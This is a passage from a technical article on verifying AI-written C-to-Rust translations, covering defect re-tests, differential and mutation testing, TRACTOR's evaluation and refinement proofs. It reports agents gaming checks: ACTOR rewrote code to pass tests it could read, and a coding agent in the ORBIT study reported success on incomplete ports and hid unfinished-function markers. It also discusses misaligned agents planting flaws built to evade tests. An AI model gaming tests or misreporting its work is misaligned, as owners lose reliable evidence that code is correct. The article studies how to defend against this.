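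All eleven had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In most of the remaining 13, the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded answer where the C did not.

The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, and 56 of those contained an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. The 86 came from seven systems:

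| System | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by the system's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Many of the accepted defects were simple. C2SaferRust's version of `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when the user asked for the last three bytes. In His2Trans's Rust translation, a function that should add a given number of characters to a text ignored the number and added them all. The C project had a test for that function, which the Rust version fails, but His2Trans had instead run 14 tests of its own, none of which called the function.

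The defects ACTOR accepted were subtler. Fourteen of the 26 translations differed from the C code only in how they read numbers. For example, C's standard functions accept " 12" with a leading space, but Rust's usual one rejects it. This matters for security when two programs must interpret a message the same way, because one may approve a request that the other reads differently.

The weakness was mostly in the choice of inputs, not in differential testing itself. FLOURINE's fuzzer had rejected every defective file that Hassnain found in FLOURINE's release, and the inputs recorded for ACTOR exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had rejected.

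The figures don't measure how often today's models make mistakes. Some of the translations date from 2024, and one of the systems used GPT-4o, an older model. Researchers who release their code may also differ from those who don't. Hassnain used Claude Code to help sort the failures into defects, then labeled a sample of 12 without seeing Claude Code's labels. The two sets of labels matched on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but differed twice on whether a case should count. The total could shift slightly, but every counted defect comes with an input that anyone can run.

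### Two faults worked through

VERT translated a C function that computes the *n*th hexagonal number, *n*(2*n* − 1). The Rust version instead adds up the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*².

| *n* | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |

The two formulas agree at 0 and 1 but at no larger number, so a single comparison at 2 or above would have exposed the fault. VERT's records still list this function as passing both checks. One check was fuzzing, but the released command only replayed saved inputs, and 504 of the 506 programs came with none. The other was a bounded model checker, which uses logic to cover every input within set limits, but its released set-up could never reach the comparison. VERT's records do not show whether the original passes came from the same set-up, so a reader who saw only "passed" could not tell whether the formulas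 had been compared.

FLOURINE's example comes from a sound-card emulator. The C function packs four bytes into one 32-bit number by shifting the second byte 8 places to the left, the third 16 and the fourth 24. Each shift of 8 places multiplies by 256. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the result should be

24 + 211 × 256 + 56 × 65,536 + 46 × 16,777,216 = 775,475,992

The Rust version shifted each byte while it was still only 8 bits wide. The shift operation it used wraps around at that width, so moving a byte by 8, 16 or 24 places left it unchanged. The function then added the four bytes:

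24 + 211 + 56 + 46 = 337

The two versions agree only if the last three bytes are all zero, which happens for about one random input in 17 million. Almost any test would catch this, and FLOURINE's fuzzer did, but the rejected file still ended up in the release. The mistake would be serious in code that packed network addresses the same way, because any two addresses whose bytes had the same sum would be packed into the same value.

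### Inputs on which the C has no right answer

To exclude undefined behavior, Hassnain counted a difference only on inputs where the C passed three tests. First, it had to run without sanitizer errors when compiled with GCC and with Clang. Sanitizers check a running program for memory errors and undefined operations. Second, it had to give the same result at three optimization levels, because a program that reads leftover memory often gives a different result when the compiler rearranges the code. Third, the result could not depend on whether C's `char` type allows negative values, which the C standard leaves to the compiler.

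Hassnain also excluded inputs that broke a condition stated in the program's documentation, and a few values that C does not specify. In total, these exclusions removed 15 of 180 candidate defects. Another five were hangs, build failures or differences without a confirmed cause, which left the 160.

The rule is fair to the translators, but it excludes inputs that matter for security. For example, when testing the C login function shown earlier, the tester would have to discard the correct password because it overflows its buffer by one byte.

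MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tests translators for DARPA's TRACTOR program, uses a different standard. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as "C means what LLVM does", where LLVM is the family of tools that compiles the C. If the compiled program reliably gives a certain output, the Rust should give it too, even where the C standard would allow anything. In practice, the laboratory's automatic scoring skips inputs known to cause undefined behavior, and staff assess them informally. They consider a silent change in the program's behavior the worst result. Keeping the old behavior or stopping with an error is better.

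A company porting its own software faces the same choice. Whichever rule it adopts, someone has to examine the discarded inputs separately, because attackers often use such inputs against C programs.

### Testing the tests

When a test finds no errors, the code may be good or the test may be weak. Mutation testing helps tell these apart. Hassnain took translations that agreed with the C code, planted one small error at a time, such as a different arithmetic operator or a constant changed by one, and ran the tests again.

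The tests caught 91% of the planted errors for a program translated by PtrTrans, 88% for FLOURINE's arithmetic functions, 53% for His2Trans and 20% for C2SaferRust. The C2SaferRust result came from 8,574 test cases that Hassnain ran on its four commands, whereas the system's own check had used 47 inputs. Some planted errors don't change what a program does, so no test could catch them. Of 935 missed errors that Hassnain could not show to be harmless in this way, 619 were in code that none of the inputs had run.

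The 160 defects are therefore a minimum, and the true number could be much higher for the programs with low scores. Testers can also use the scores to decide what to test next. If most missed errors are in code that never ran, they need inputs that reach that code, because more inputs like the earlier ones would achieve little.

Only one of the 34 translators in the survey, Heimdall, came with a report of how its check handled translations known to be wrong. Hassnain recommends reporting this with every success rate.

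### Why the inputs should be new to the translator

Once a translator has repaired its code to pass a test, only held-out inputs can check the result independently. Of the 25 surveyed systems that run tests during repair, only six have reported results on held-out inputs, and for two of those the results cover only part of the evaluation.

Schesch and Ernst tested ACTOR on CRUST-Bench, a collection of 100 C projects, each with Rust tests that people adapted from the C ones. They set aside 13 projects whose adapted tests contained errors. ACTOR passed the tests for 56 of the remaining 87 projects without seeing them, and for 82 when it could read them and repair its code.

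They then examined the 26 projects that made up the difference. Five contained real translation errors, which the tests helped the agent fix. In the other 21, the test required something the agent could not have worked out from the C code. For instance, one C library prints a line break after each entry, but the benchmark's Rust test requires text without one. The agent's first translation matched the C code and failed the test. Once the agent could read the test, it wrote code that passed but no longer matched the C.

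An agent that can read a test can therefore pass it without reproducing the old program's behavior. ACTOR did this openly and by design. If the model may be misaligned, tests it has read are even weaker evidence, so the owner should keep some test inputs inaccessible to the model.

New inputs can also come from a second agent. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ACToR, a different system from ACTOR. It uses an agent-built differential fuzzer to search for inputs on which the C and Rust programs behave differently, then adds those inputs to the tests that the translation must pass. The paper scores the result on inputs that neither step used.

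### How TRACTOR tests its translators

In TRACTOR, six teams build translators, and a separate group, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, writes the test programs, runs the translators and scores the results. Okhravi and colleagues list four qualities in rough order of importance: functional correctness, safety, performance and idiomatic style, meaning code that a skilled Rust programmer would write.

A translation is functionally correct if its observable output matches the original C code's on every test. For a complete program, that output is the printed text, the error text and the return code. The laboratory can also compare which files each version created, changed or deleted. For a library, it compares the results that other C code would receive, since the Rust has to work as a drop-in replacement. Okhravi and colleagues state that this standard is empirical and covers only the behavior that the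 tests exercise.

The laboratory gives the teams some test programs six months before an evaluation and does not show them the others in advance. When a translator runs, it receives the C code and the files needed to build it, but not the test inputs or expected outputs.

The programs get harder over time. The first set, Battery 01, avoids the parts of C that fit Rust badly, such as dynamically allocated memory. Battery 02 includes these, along with data that several parts of a program can change. There are also larger projects, up to a modified version of libgit2 with about 100,000 lines.

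Battery 02 also includes a few entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants deliberately make a program's real behavior hard to see in the source. The laboratory uses them to test whether a translation is faithful. A translator scores well by reproducing whatever the program does, including anything its author concealed, so a high score doesn't show whether the translator would warn the owner about concealed behavior.

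*ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) cites an average pass rate of 82.2% for the six teams on the first battery, with a range of 48.0% to 98.7%. Libgit2 was much harder. Schesch and Ernst report the TRACTOR team's finding that five of the six translators did not come close to a correct version. The exception was ACTOR, which had passed every program in Battery 01. Success on small programs therefore predicted little about success on a large one.

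A passing test is also evidence only about the code it runs. Okhravi and colleagues describe a translation in which one team's tool wrote a function in safe Rust, which was the program's goal, and an unsafe wrapper to connect it to C. The wrapper contained a second copy of the whole function and never called the safe one, so tests that went through the wrapper would not have checked the safe version.

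Writing enough tests is a major part of the cost of rewriting a large old program, and AI can now do some of it. Arvinte and Cornelius gave the model Claude Mythos Preview 68 C libraries from Battery 02 and asked it to write tests that exercised every branch, meaning each way a decision in the code can go, without causing undefined behavior. The tests covered a median of 91% of branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. When Intel's translator used these tests to correct its work, it did as well as with tests written by experts. In two libraries with low coverage, the remaining code could not be reached through the public functions, so tests from outside could never run it.

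Wallach, who runs TRACTOR, told other researchers that "evidence of code equivalence is harder still" than translation. Tests that are easy to run do not fully solve this problem. TRACTOR has to persuade a team to abandon C code it has relied on for years.

### What a percentage of validated code covers

Some systems report how much of a translated program they have validated by comparing its outputs with the original's. Zhang, David and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models*, translated seven projects from Go to Rust, the largest with 6,600 lines. Their tool, Oxidizer, runs the Go project's tests and records each function's inputs and outputs. It then runs the Rust version of each function on the recorded inputs, with stand-ins for any other functions it calls, so that a failure can be traced to a single function. On average,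 73% of functions passed, ranging from 63% to 86% across projects.

Checking functions one at a time makes faults easier to find, but the inputs come from the old tests, so the validation covered malformed files only if those tests included them. The remaining 27% of functions may have been correct, but the validation did not show that they matched the Go code, and a program normally needs all of its functions.

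Dehghan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, count assertions instead. Their system, Rustine, translated 23 C projects, and the translations passed 1,063,099 of 1,221,192 assertions, or 87%. The tests ran 72.2% of the lines on average. They argue that a pass rate means little without a coverage figure, because many projects have tests that reach little of the code, or that contain no assertions and so fail only if the program crashes.

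Farrukh and colleagues show that passing tests can be misleading. They asked an ordinary coding agent to translate C projects to Rust in a single attempt. The Rust covered only 64.4% of the original functions, and its tests covered only 3.0% of the original test cases, yet the code built and passed those tests, and the agent reported success. With some models, an agent also replaced the marker for an unfinished function with a to-do comment. Their system, ORBIT, therefore uses ordinary software to check each agent's claim that a function is finished or that the code compiles.

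The three percentages measure different things (functions, assertions and test cases), so they can't be used to rank the systems. An owner who hears that a port is "87% equivalent" needs to know what the 87% is a percentage of, who chose the test inputs, and how much of the code those inputs exercised.

### Accidents and intent

Differential testing can also find deliberate flaws, but the studies above measured only unintentional mistakes. None measured how often it catches flaws designed to evade it.

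The results do not carry over to deliberate flaws because the formula for missed faults needs a value for *p*, the share of inputs on which the fault shows. Testers can roughly estimate *p* for accidental bugs from experience with similar ones, but they have no basis for estimating it for a deliberate flaw, because whoever planted the flaw influenced that share. A million passed tests then rule out flaws that show often on the kind of inputs tried, but they give no probability that the code is free of others. The same holds for Anthropic's comparison on live Messages API traffic. Mutation scores are also limited in this way, because a script, rather than an adversary, chose where to plant the errors.

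Two programs can also pass a differential test while differing in effects that the harness doesn't record. Lincoln Laboratory first compared printed output and return codes, then added changes to files. It expects to extend its definition of equivalence again when its test programs start to use networks.

A poor result is easier to interpret than a good one, because a check that misses accidental faults gives no assurance that it would catch deliberate ones. Hassnain's re-test shows that many published checks miss accidental faults. Nobody had tried to hide the fault in the hexagonal-number function, which gave a wrong answer for every *n* above 1, yet its makers' records still listed the function as correct.

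## Proving that new code matches old code

A proof that the new code matches the old removes the need to guess how often a planted flaw would show up in differential tests. But proofs are harder to get than test results, and no tool can produce one for every pair of programs.

### Why no tool can compare every pair of programs

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. A short argument shows that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same output. Take any program P. Suppose the old program accepts a whole number *n* and always returns 0, while the new program runs P for *n* steps, then returns 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't.

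These two programs match on every input exactly when P never finishes. A tool that could always tell whether two programs match could therefore also tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Testing doesn't get around this, because if P finishes only after a billion steps, the two programs agree for every smaller *n*.

Some practical methods avoid the limit by checking only small inputs and short runs. Others accept only simple kinds of program. Others leave a person or an AI agent to find a proof, then check it. Ports are also easier to verify than arbitrary pairs of programs, because the new code usually follows the structure of the old.

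### Comparing two circuits

A circuit without memory or feedback is the simplest case. It has a fixed number of inputs, each 0 or 1, so a complete comparison of two such circuits always finishes. Suppose the old circuit computes NOT (a AND b). One engineer proposes replacing it with (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and another proposes (NOT a) AND (NOT b).

| a | b | Old circuit | With OR | With AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
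| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An equivalence checker gets the same answer without filling in the table. It connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and feeds both outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when they differ. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for inputs that produce a 1. The OR version has no such inputs, which proves the circuits equivalent. For the AND version, the solver might return a = 0 and b = 1, which anyone can check by hand.

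Checking every row of a truth table is impractical for larger circuits. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs and 2^64 possible input combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A solver can often finish quickly because a single contradiction rules out a huge number of combinations at once. But it isn't guaranteed to finish quickly, and it often struggles with circuits that divide large numbers.

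The same method works for software without loops, because each addition or comparison corresponds to a fixed arrangement of gates. A loop has no fixed arrangement, because the number of times it runs can vary.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker replaces each loop with *k* copies of its body and gives the result to a solver. The check covers every input for which no loop runs more than *k* times.

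*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) used this method to check Rust code written by language models. To make the oracle, the system compiles the old program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that compilers for most major languages can produce, and then converts that to Rust with a rule-based tool called rWasm. The resulting Rust is almost unreadable. A language model separately writes a readable translation of the old program, and VERT compares the two Rust versions.

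VERT compares the versions in three stages, starting with random tests. The model checker Kani then tries to prove that the versions agree on every run within the loop limit. In the last stage, Kani raises the limit and also checks that no loop can exceed it. If this stage succeeds, the limit has not excluded any runs.

With Anthropic's Claude 2 as the translator, 54% of the programs passed the random tests, 42% passed the bounded check, and only 43 of about 1,400 passed the last stage. Each stage had a 120-second limit. Even these counts may be too high, because Hassnain later found defects in VERT's released checks.

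VERT's last stage also has a gap, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It tries lists no longer than the one in the sample call it starts from, so it misses any difference that appears only with longer lists. This matters for security because many flaws, including buffer overflows, depend on long inputs. Bun's crash needed more than a quarter of a million long file names, far more than a loop limit of a few dozen would cover.

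### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of actual values and records a formula for the result of each path through the code. Bai and Palit (2025), in *RustAssure*, applied it to both the C and the Rust version of a function and compared the formulas. One fault they found was in a translation of libcsv, a library for reading tables stored as text. Simplified, the C and Rust lines were:

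```c
if (p) p->blk_size = size;
```

```rust
if p.blk_size != 0 { p.blk_size = size; }
```

Given a valid pointer, the C code always changes the setting to the requested value, *s*. The Rust code does this only if the setting's previous value, *b*, is not 0. If *b* is 0, the setting stays at 0. The extra condition in the Rust formula exposes this fault, which a tester would have found only by trying the function on a setting that started at 0.

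Another fault was in a library that decodes text. For some invalid text, the C code returned the first byte unchanged, but the Rust code returned a half-decoded value. The library's own tests missed this because they checked only the error code for invalid text.

Loops limit this method too, because every extra repetition can open new paths. RustAssure gave the functions lists of 100 elements and stopped after 180 minutes, so matching formulas are evidence only about the paths it explored. It also compared the formulas by their structure instead of using a solver to check whether they always have the same value. Two formulas that mean the same thing can therefore raise a false alarm, so a mismatch is only a reason to look closer. On the five programs tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 89.8% of the functions, and 72% of those functions' outputs had matching formulas.

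### Checking the translation instead of the translator

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each translation a compiler makes. Previously, engineers who wanted to be sure of a compiler had to prove it correct in advance and redo the proof whenever anyone changed it. In their method, an analyzer receives the original and translated programs and produces either a proof that the translation is correct or a counterexample, a case in which the two programs behave differently. A separate program checks the proof, and Pnueli and colleagues wanted this checker to be simple enough that people could almost verify it by reading it.

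Translation validation suits AI translation well because it doesn't depend on how the new code was produced. It therefore requires no assumptions about the translator's competence or aims. Nobody can prove in advance that a language model translates correctly, and the same model may translate the same file differently on another run.

Pnueli and colleagues applied the idea to a compiler that turned SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. One of their programs reads a number such as 3, outputs 3, 2 and 1, and then reads the next number. Each step in SIGNAL becomes several C statements, so the C program passes through intermediate states that the original never has. They therefore compared the two programs at only one point in each cycle, where the values should correspond.

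### Refinement

The relation they checked is called refinement. Write Beh(P) for the set of all behaviors that program P can have. A behavior is a record of one run that includes everything visible from outside, such as the input, any reading or writing of files, and the result. The new program refines the old one if

Beh(new) ⊆ Beh(old)

This means the new program never does anything the old one could not have done. Because each record includes the input, this condition covers all inputs at once. Equivalence is stricter and requires Beh(new) = Beh(old).

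Refinement and equivalence differ when the old program has more than one permitted behavior for an input. Undefined behavior permits every outcome. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, gives the example of a function that divides *x* by *y*. Dividing by zero is undefined, so for *y* = 0 the set Beh(old) contains every possible result. A new version that returns 8888 when *y* is 0 and otherwise divides as before refines the old function, because 8888 is one of the permitted results. The old function does not refine the new one, which permits only 8888 when *y* is 0.

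Owners who move code from C to Rust usually want refinement, which is a one-way relation, rather than equivalence. If a Rust program stops with an error where the C program would have corrupted memory, it refines the C program but is not equivalent to it. A check for strict equivalence would therefore reject the improvement that motivated the port. When the old program has exactly one behavior for each input, refinement and equivalence are the same.

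If program A refines program B and B refines C, then A refines C, so engineers can prove a long translation correct in stages.

### An operating system kernel and a compiler

A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler can introduce errors. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) addressed this problem for seL4, the small core of an operating system. Earlier work had used more than 200,000 lines of formal proof to show that seL4's C code met its specification. The paper extended that result from about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 machine instructions that the ordinary compiler gcc produced.

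Sewell and colleagues converted the C code into a graph of simple operations, and used a detailed model of the ARM processor to convert the machine code into the same form. Two solvers then helped to prove that the second graph refined the first. If gcc had miscompiled any of the functions covered, the proof would have failed. Miscompilation is a practical concern, and the paper cites a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. For a rewrite, a proof of this kind can partly establish whether the shipped program came from the code that passed the checks, without anyone having to trust the compiler.

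The proof left out seL4's roughly 600 lines of hand-written assembly and the operations that control hardware directly. It covered all the previously verified functions only when the kernel was compiled at a lower optimization level, which made it 15–20% slower than at the standard level.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) brought translation validation to LLVM with *Alive2*. Their tool takes a function before and after LLVM optimizes it and uses a solver to check that the second version refines the first. They ran it on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs, although every test was passing. Lopes and Regehr explain that the tests were often crude. For instance, a test that LLVM replaces a division with a faster shift might only look for a shift in the output, without checking that the result is still correct.

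Alive2 is fully automatic, but it checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations and handles one function at a time. Lopes and Regehr note that this bounded problem is decidable, unlike the general one, but that the solver still often runs out of time.

The project also revealed that LLVM's official description was vague about how one instruction handles undefined values. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible readings and found that different parts of the compiler used several of them, which had led to wrongly compiled programs. People have to settle what code means before they can prove things about it.

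### How R2C2 proves a port

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) removed the loop limit in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, published in November. Their tool, R2C2, has AI agents write a refinement proof for each translation, and a proof assistant called Rocq checks every step. The paper's main example is a function that reports whether a list contains the same number twice. In C, with clearer variable names, it is:

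```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *list, size_t len) {
    int copy[len];
    memcpy(copy, list, sizeof copy);
    sort(copy, copy + len);
    for (size_t i = 1; i < len; i++)
        if (copy[i - 1] == copy[i])
            return true;
    return false;
}
```

The Rust translation has no visible loop:

```rust
pub fn has_duplicate(list: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let mut copy = list.to_vec();
    copy.sort();
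    copy.windows(2).any(|w| w[0] == w[1])
}
```

Both functions copy the list, sort the copy so that equal numbers are side by side, and compare each number with its neighbor. For the list 3, 1, 3, the sorted copy is 1, 3, 3. Both functions compare 1 with 3, then 3 with 3, which are equal, so they return "true".

R2C2 first compiles both functions to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the compilers for C and Rust both use on the way to machine code. This is necessary because the mathematical definitions of C and Rust, which researchers developed separately, describe behavior in different terms. The Rust function has an ordinary loop in LLVM IR.

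The two versions still store their data differently. In this example, C stores a list of numbers as a pointer to the first number and a separate length, while Rust stores it as a record that holds a pointer, a length and a capacity. One agent therefore decides which arguments correspond and what they both represent, which Kim and colleagues call an abstract value. R2C2 then generates a wrapper for each function. Each wrapper takes an abstract list, stores it in the format its language expects, runs the function, and converts the results back.

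The full proof is a chain of four refinements. Three deal with issues such as handling library functions, and Kim and colleagues proved these once for all programs. The fourth is specific to each program, and a second agent has to prove it.

For the duplicate finder, this proof follows both functions side by side. Both start with the same list and copy it. According to their descriptions, the two sorting functions keep the same numbers and put them in ascending order, so the sorted copies also represent the same list.

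For the loops, the agent has to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every repetition. Here, the invariant is that both programs are about to compare the numbers at positions *i* − 1 and *i* of the same sorted list. If the two numbers are equal or the list ends there, both loops stop with the same answer. Otherwise both move on to *i* + 1, and the invariant is true again. This argument covers lists of every length because it doesn't depend on how many times the loop has run. A model checker limited to 14 repetitions would have covered only lists of up to 15 numbers.

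Rocq then checks the finished proof. If the agent instead concludes that the translation is wrong, it must supply an input on which the programs differ, and R2C2 runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference.

### What R2C2 proved, and what it did not

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs from VERT's collection, which an OpenAI model had translated into Rust. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct. The average case took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91, though half cost $1.09 or less. The most expensive case, which had three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31.

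R2C2 produced counterexamples for another 26 translations. Kim and colleagues examined these by hand and found that three of the translations were actually wrong. One handles a text's length differently from the C code, which stores it in a 32-bit number. Given a text of 2^32 + 3 characters, the C program computes a length of 3 and processes three characters, while the Rust program tries to process all of them and stops with an error. Few testers would try a text of more than four billion characters. The other two translations differ from the C code only if the computer runs out of memory, a difference the code's owner might reasonably accept.

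The remaining 23 counterexamples were false alarms, 20 from integer overflow and three from reading past the end of a row in a table. The C code's behavior was undefined on those inputs, so any behavior was acceptable in the Rust. But the compiler had turned the C into LLVM IR with one specific behavior, and the Rust did not match it. These alarms take time to investigate, but each one also identifies an input on which the old program's behavior is undefined.

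R2C2 could not handle the last seven programs because they used features it does not support.

Kim and colleagues also ran VERT and RustAssure on the same 519 translations. VERT validated 158 and RustAssure 147, both only up to a limit, and neither produced a valid counterexample for any of the three wrong translations. VERT reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, and none was a real error. In 32 cases, VERT required strict equality where refinement would have allowed a difference.

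These programs were tiny, averaging 13.3 lines with a maximum of 154. Kim and colleagues ran a harder test on QOI, a 312-line image-compression library that reads and writes files. R2C2 took 12.6 hours to prove that the translated reading function matched the original, and 7 hours for the writing function. It treated each opening, reading or closing of a file as a visible event and required both versions to produce the same events. A port that read a file in one operation, where the C program used several, would therefore fail even if it was correct.

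The QOI proof is encouraging because an image reader is typical security-critical code. But Bun's old code was about 1,700 times as long as QOI. Among the 519 small programs, cost rose most clearly with the length of the compiled code, and nobody has shown what it would be for programs of Bun's size. For now, R2C2 is more realistic for a single parser or password check than for a whole product.

### Who and what still needs to be trusted

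A careless or dishonest agent cannot get a false proof accepted, because it can change only its own proof files, not the theorem, and Rocq rejects any step that does not follow. R2C2 also checks that the agent has added no assumptions and left no gaps. A misaligned agent could fail to find a proof that exists, but the owner would see the failure. This is a big advantage over AI review of AI code, where a misaligned reviewer can approve a bad change.

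The work of the agent that matches the arguments needs a separate check, because its choices become part of the theorem. Rocq can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is the one the owner wanted. If a function takes two lists, for example, somebody should check that the agent paired them correctly. The matching is short enough for a person to read.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to mean anything. For R2C2, it includes Rocq's proof checker, the definition of refinement, and the semantics, or mathematical description, of LLVM IR. Lopes and colleagues' difficulties with LLVM's official description show that such a semantics is not easy to get right.

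The trusted base also includes R2C2's descriptions of library functions, such as the two sorting functions. R2C2 has 25 for C, 49 for Rust and 29 for operations built into LLVM. If the description of a Rust function is wrong, R2C2 can prove a faulty port correct. A larger program would need many more descriptions. If an AI model wrote them, people would have to check them much more carefully than the proofs.

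Finally, the theorem covers only LLVM IR, so applying it to the C source and the shipped Rust program requires trusting the compilers. An owner who ships a build with different compiler settings from the ones R2C2 uses is also trusting that the compiler preserves the program's behavior and that the settings don't change which code the build includes, as they did in Bun, where release builds dropped a function call. The seL4 work shows that people can also prove the step to machine code, but R2C2 does not attempt it.

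R2C2 also assumes that the translation uses only safe Rust, so Bun's port, which has roughly 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, would not qualify as a whole.

### What refinement leaves open

Refinement places no requirement on the new program for inputs where the old program's behavior is undefined. The C login function from earlier has undefined behavior on every text of eight or more characters, so a Rust port could log the user in for any such text and still refine the C function.

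The seL4 proof does not have this gap for the code it covers, because the earlier work had already proved that the undefined operations could never occur. Owners of ordinary C programs seldom have such a proof. They can instead look for inputs that cause undefined behavior and decide how the new program should handle them, or prove the new code's security properties directly.

Restrictions on the input can leave a similar gap, because the proof does not cover excluded inputs. R2C2 lets its user exclude some inputs, for instance by stating that a number is never negative, and Kim and colleagues chose such restrictions by hand for each of their programs. If the function receives untrusted data, other code has to enforce the restriction before the function runs.

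The definition also leaves out timing. R2C2 compares behaviors such as results and file operations, but not how long they take, so a refinement proof misses timing leaks just as a comparison of outputs does. Sewell, in a doctoral thesis on the seL4 work, treats timing as separate from correctness, but as something the same tools can help with.

Refinement also doesn't protect secrets by itself. If the C program leaves part of a result uninitialized, R2C2 accepts any value that the Rust program puts there, which could include part of a secret key. The seL4 researchers proved separately that information could not flow where it shouldn't, and the binary proof then extended that property to the machine code.

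### Translators that follow fixed rules

Another option is to convert the code with a rule-based translator instead of an AI model. These translators apply rules that people wrote, usually to one statement at a time. C2Rust, for example, turns C into unsafe Rust that closely follows the original.

In a rule-based tool, a faulty rule causes the same error wherever it applies, and correcting the rule removes every instance. Kim and colleagues found this kind of error in VERT's automatic preparation of the code, which changed the behavior of 23 programs before VERT compared anything. In some cases, it replaced a precise type of number with a less precise one. A language model, by contrast, can translate the same pattern correctly a hundred times and then get it wrong. Yang and colleagues show a translation in which Claude 2 changed a minus sign to a plus in otherwise readable code, and they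 warn that a reviewer could miss it.

Fixed rules also make sabotage harder. The translator treats a password check like any other code unless somebody has written a rule that singles it out, and people can inspect the rules once instead of every translation. In principle they could prove the whole translator correct, but Kim and colleagues report that nobody has done so for any existing C-to-Rust translator.

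The disadvantage of rule-based translation is the quality of the Rust. Bai and Palit compared RustAssure with CROWN, a rule-based translator, on the same five programs. CROWN's output compiled for 97.3% of the functions and behaved like the C code when run. But it declared 271 raw pointers (memory addresses that the compiler does not check), compared with 35 for RustAssure. People usually move to Rust to remove unchecked memory access, so a faithful translation of this kind may achieve little of what the code's owner wanted.

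VERT combines the two approaches by using the rule-based version as the oracle and giving people the model's version to maintain. The unreadable rule-based version never has to ship, but somebody still has to show that the two versions match.

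## Proving security properties of the new code itself

A refinement proof shows that the new program behaves like the old one, flaws included. A proof can also leave out the old program and show that the new one never does some specified thing. This rules out the specified behavior even if the old code had the same flaw, or if the old C was undefined on the input that triggers it. But someone has to specify the behavior, and most of the disagreement about these proofs concerns that step.

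### One property in words and in logic

For the login function, a useful property is that nobody gets in without the password. In logic, with *t* for the typed text, it becomes:

for every *t*: check(*t*) = yes ⇒ *t* = "open-now"

The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is true as well.

The proof for the Rust version takes one step, because the function returns the result of that comparison. The C version has no proof because the statement is false for it, since a long enough text can overwrite `granted`. Anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck at `strcpy`, because they couldn't show that the text fits in the space. Proof attempts often find bugs this way.

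A valid proof covers every possible input text, including one that only a saboteur knows. If the function accepted a second password, the statement would have no valid proof, even if nobody ever typed that password.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, applied this idea to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software.

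A fuzz test is a short program with an entry point that takes raw bytes and passes them to the library. The fuzzer calls it again and again with new bytes, and reports a bug if the program crashes, makes a memory error or fails an assertion. The test therefore already contains a definition of failure. To get a theorem from it, one replaces "the bytes that the fuzzer tried" with "any bytes":

for every input *x* under 64 MB: every run of the program on *x* ends in a normal exit

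EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 entry points exit normally on every input under 64 MB, meaning without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

The value of such a theorem depends on the test behind it. If a test compresses the input, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, proving that the assertion never fails proves that the round trip always works. If a test only parses a file and discards the result, the proof shows that the parser never crashes, but not that it reads the file correctly.

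According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), fuzz tests were converted to formal specifications automatically. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them against the specifications. The theorems are about machine instructions, so a compiler error that introduced a crash would have made the proof fail. The instructions are for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set.

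That protection is useful even for Rust. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program in safe Rust that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler should have rejected the program but accepted it because of a bug more than seven years old. A proof about Rust source code that assumed the compiler's memory rules were correct would have missed this.

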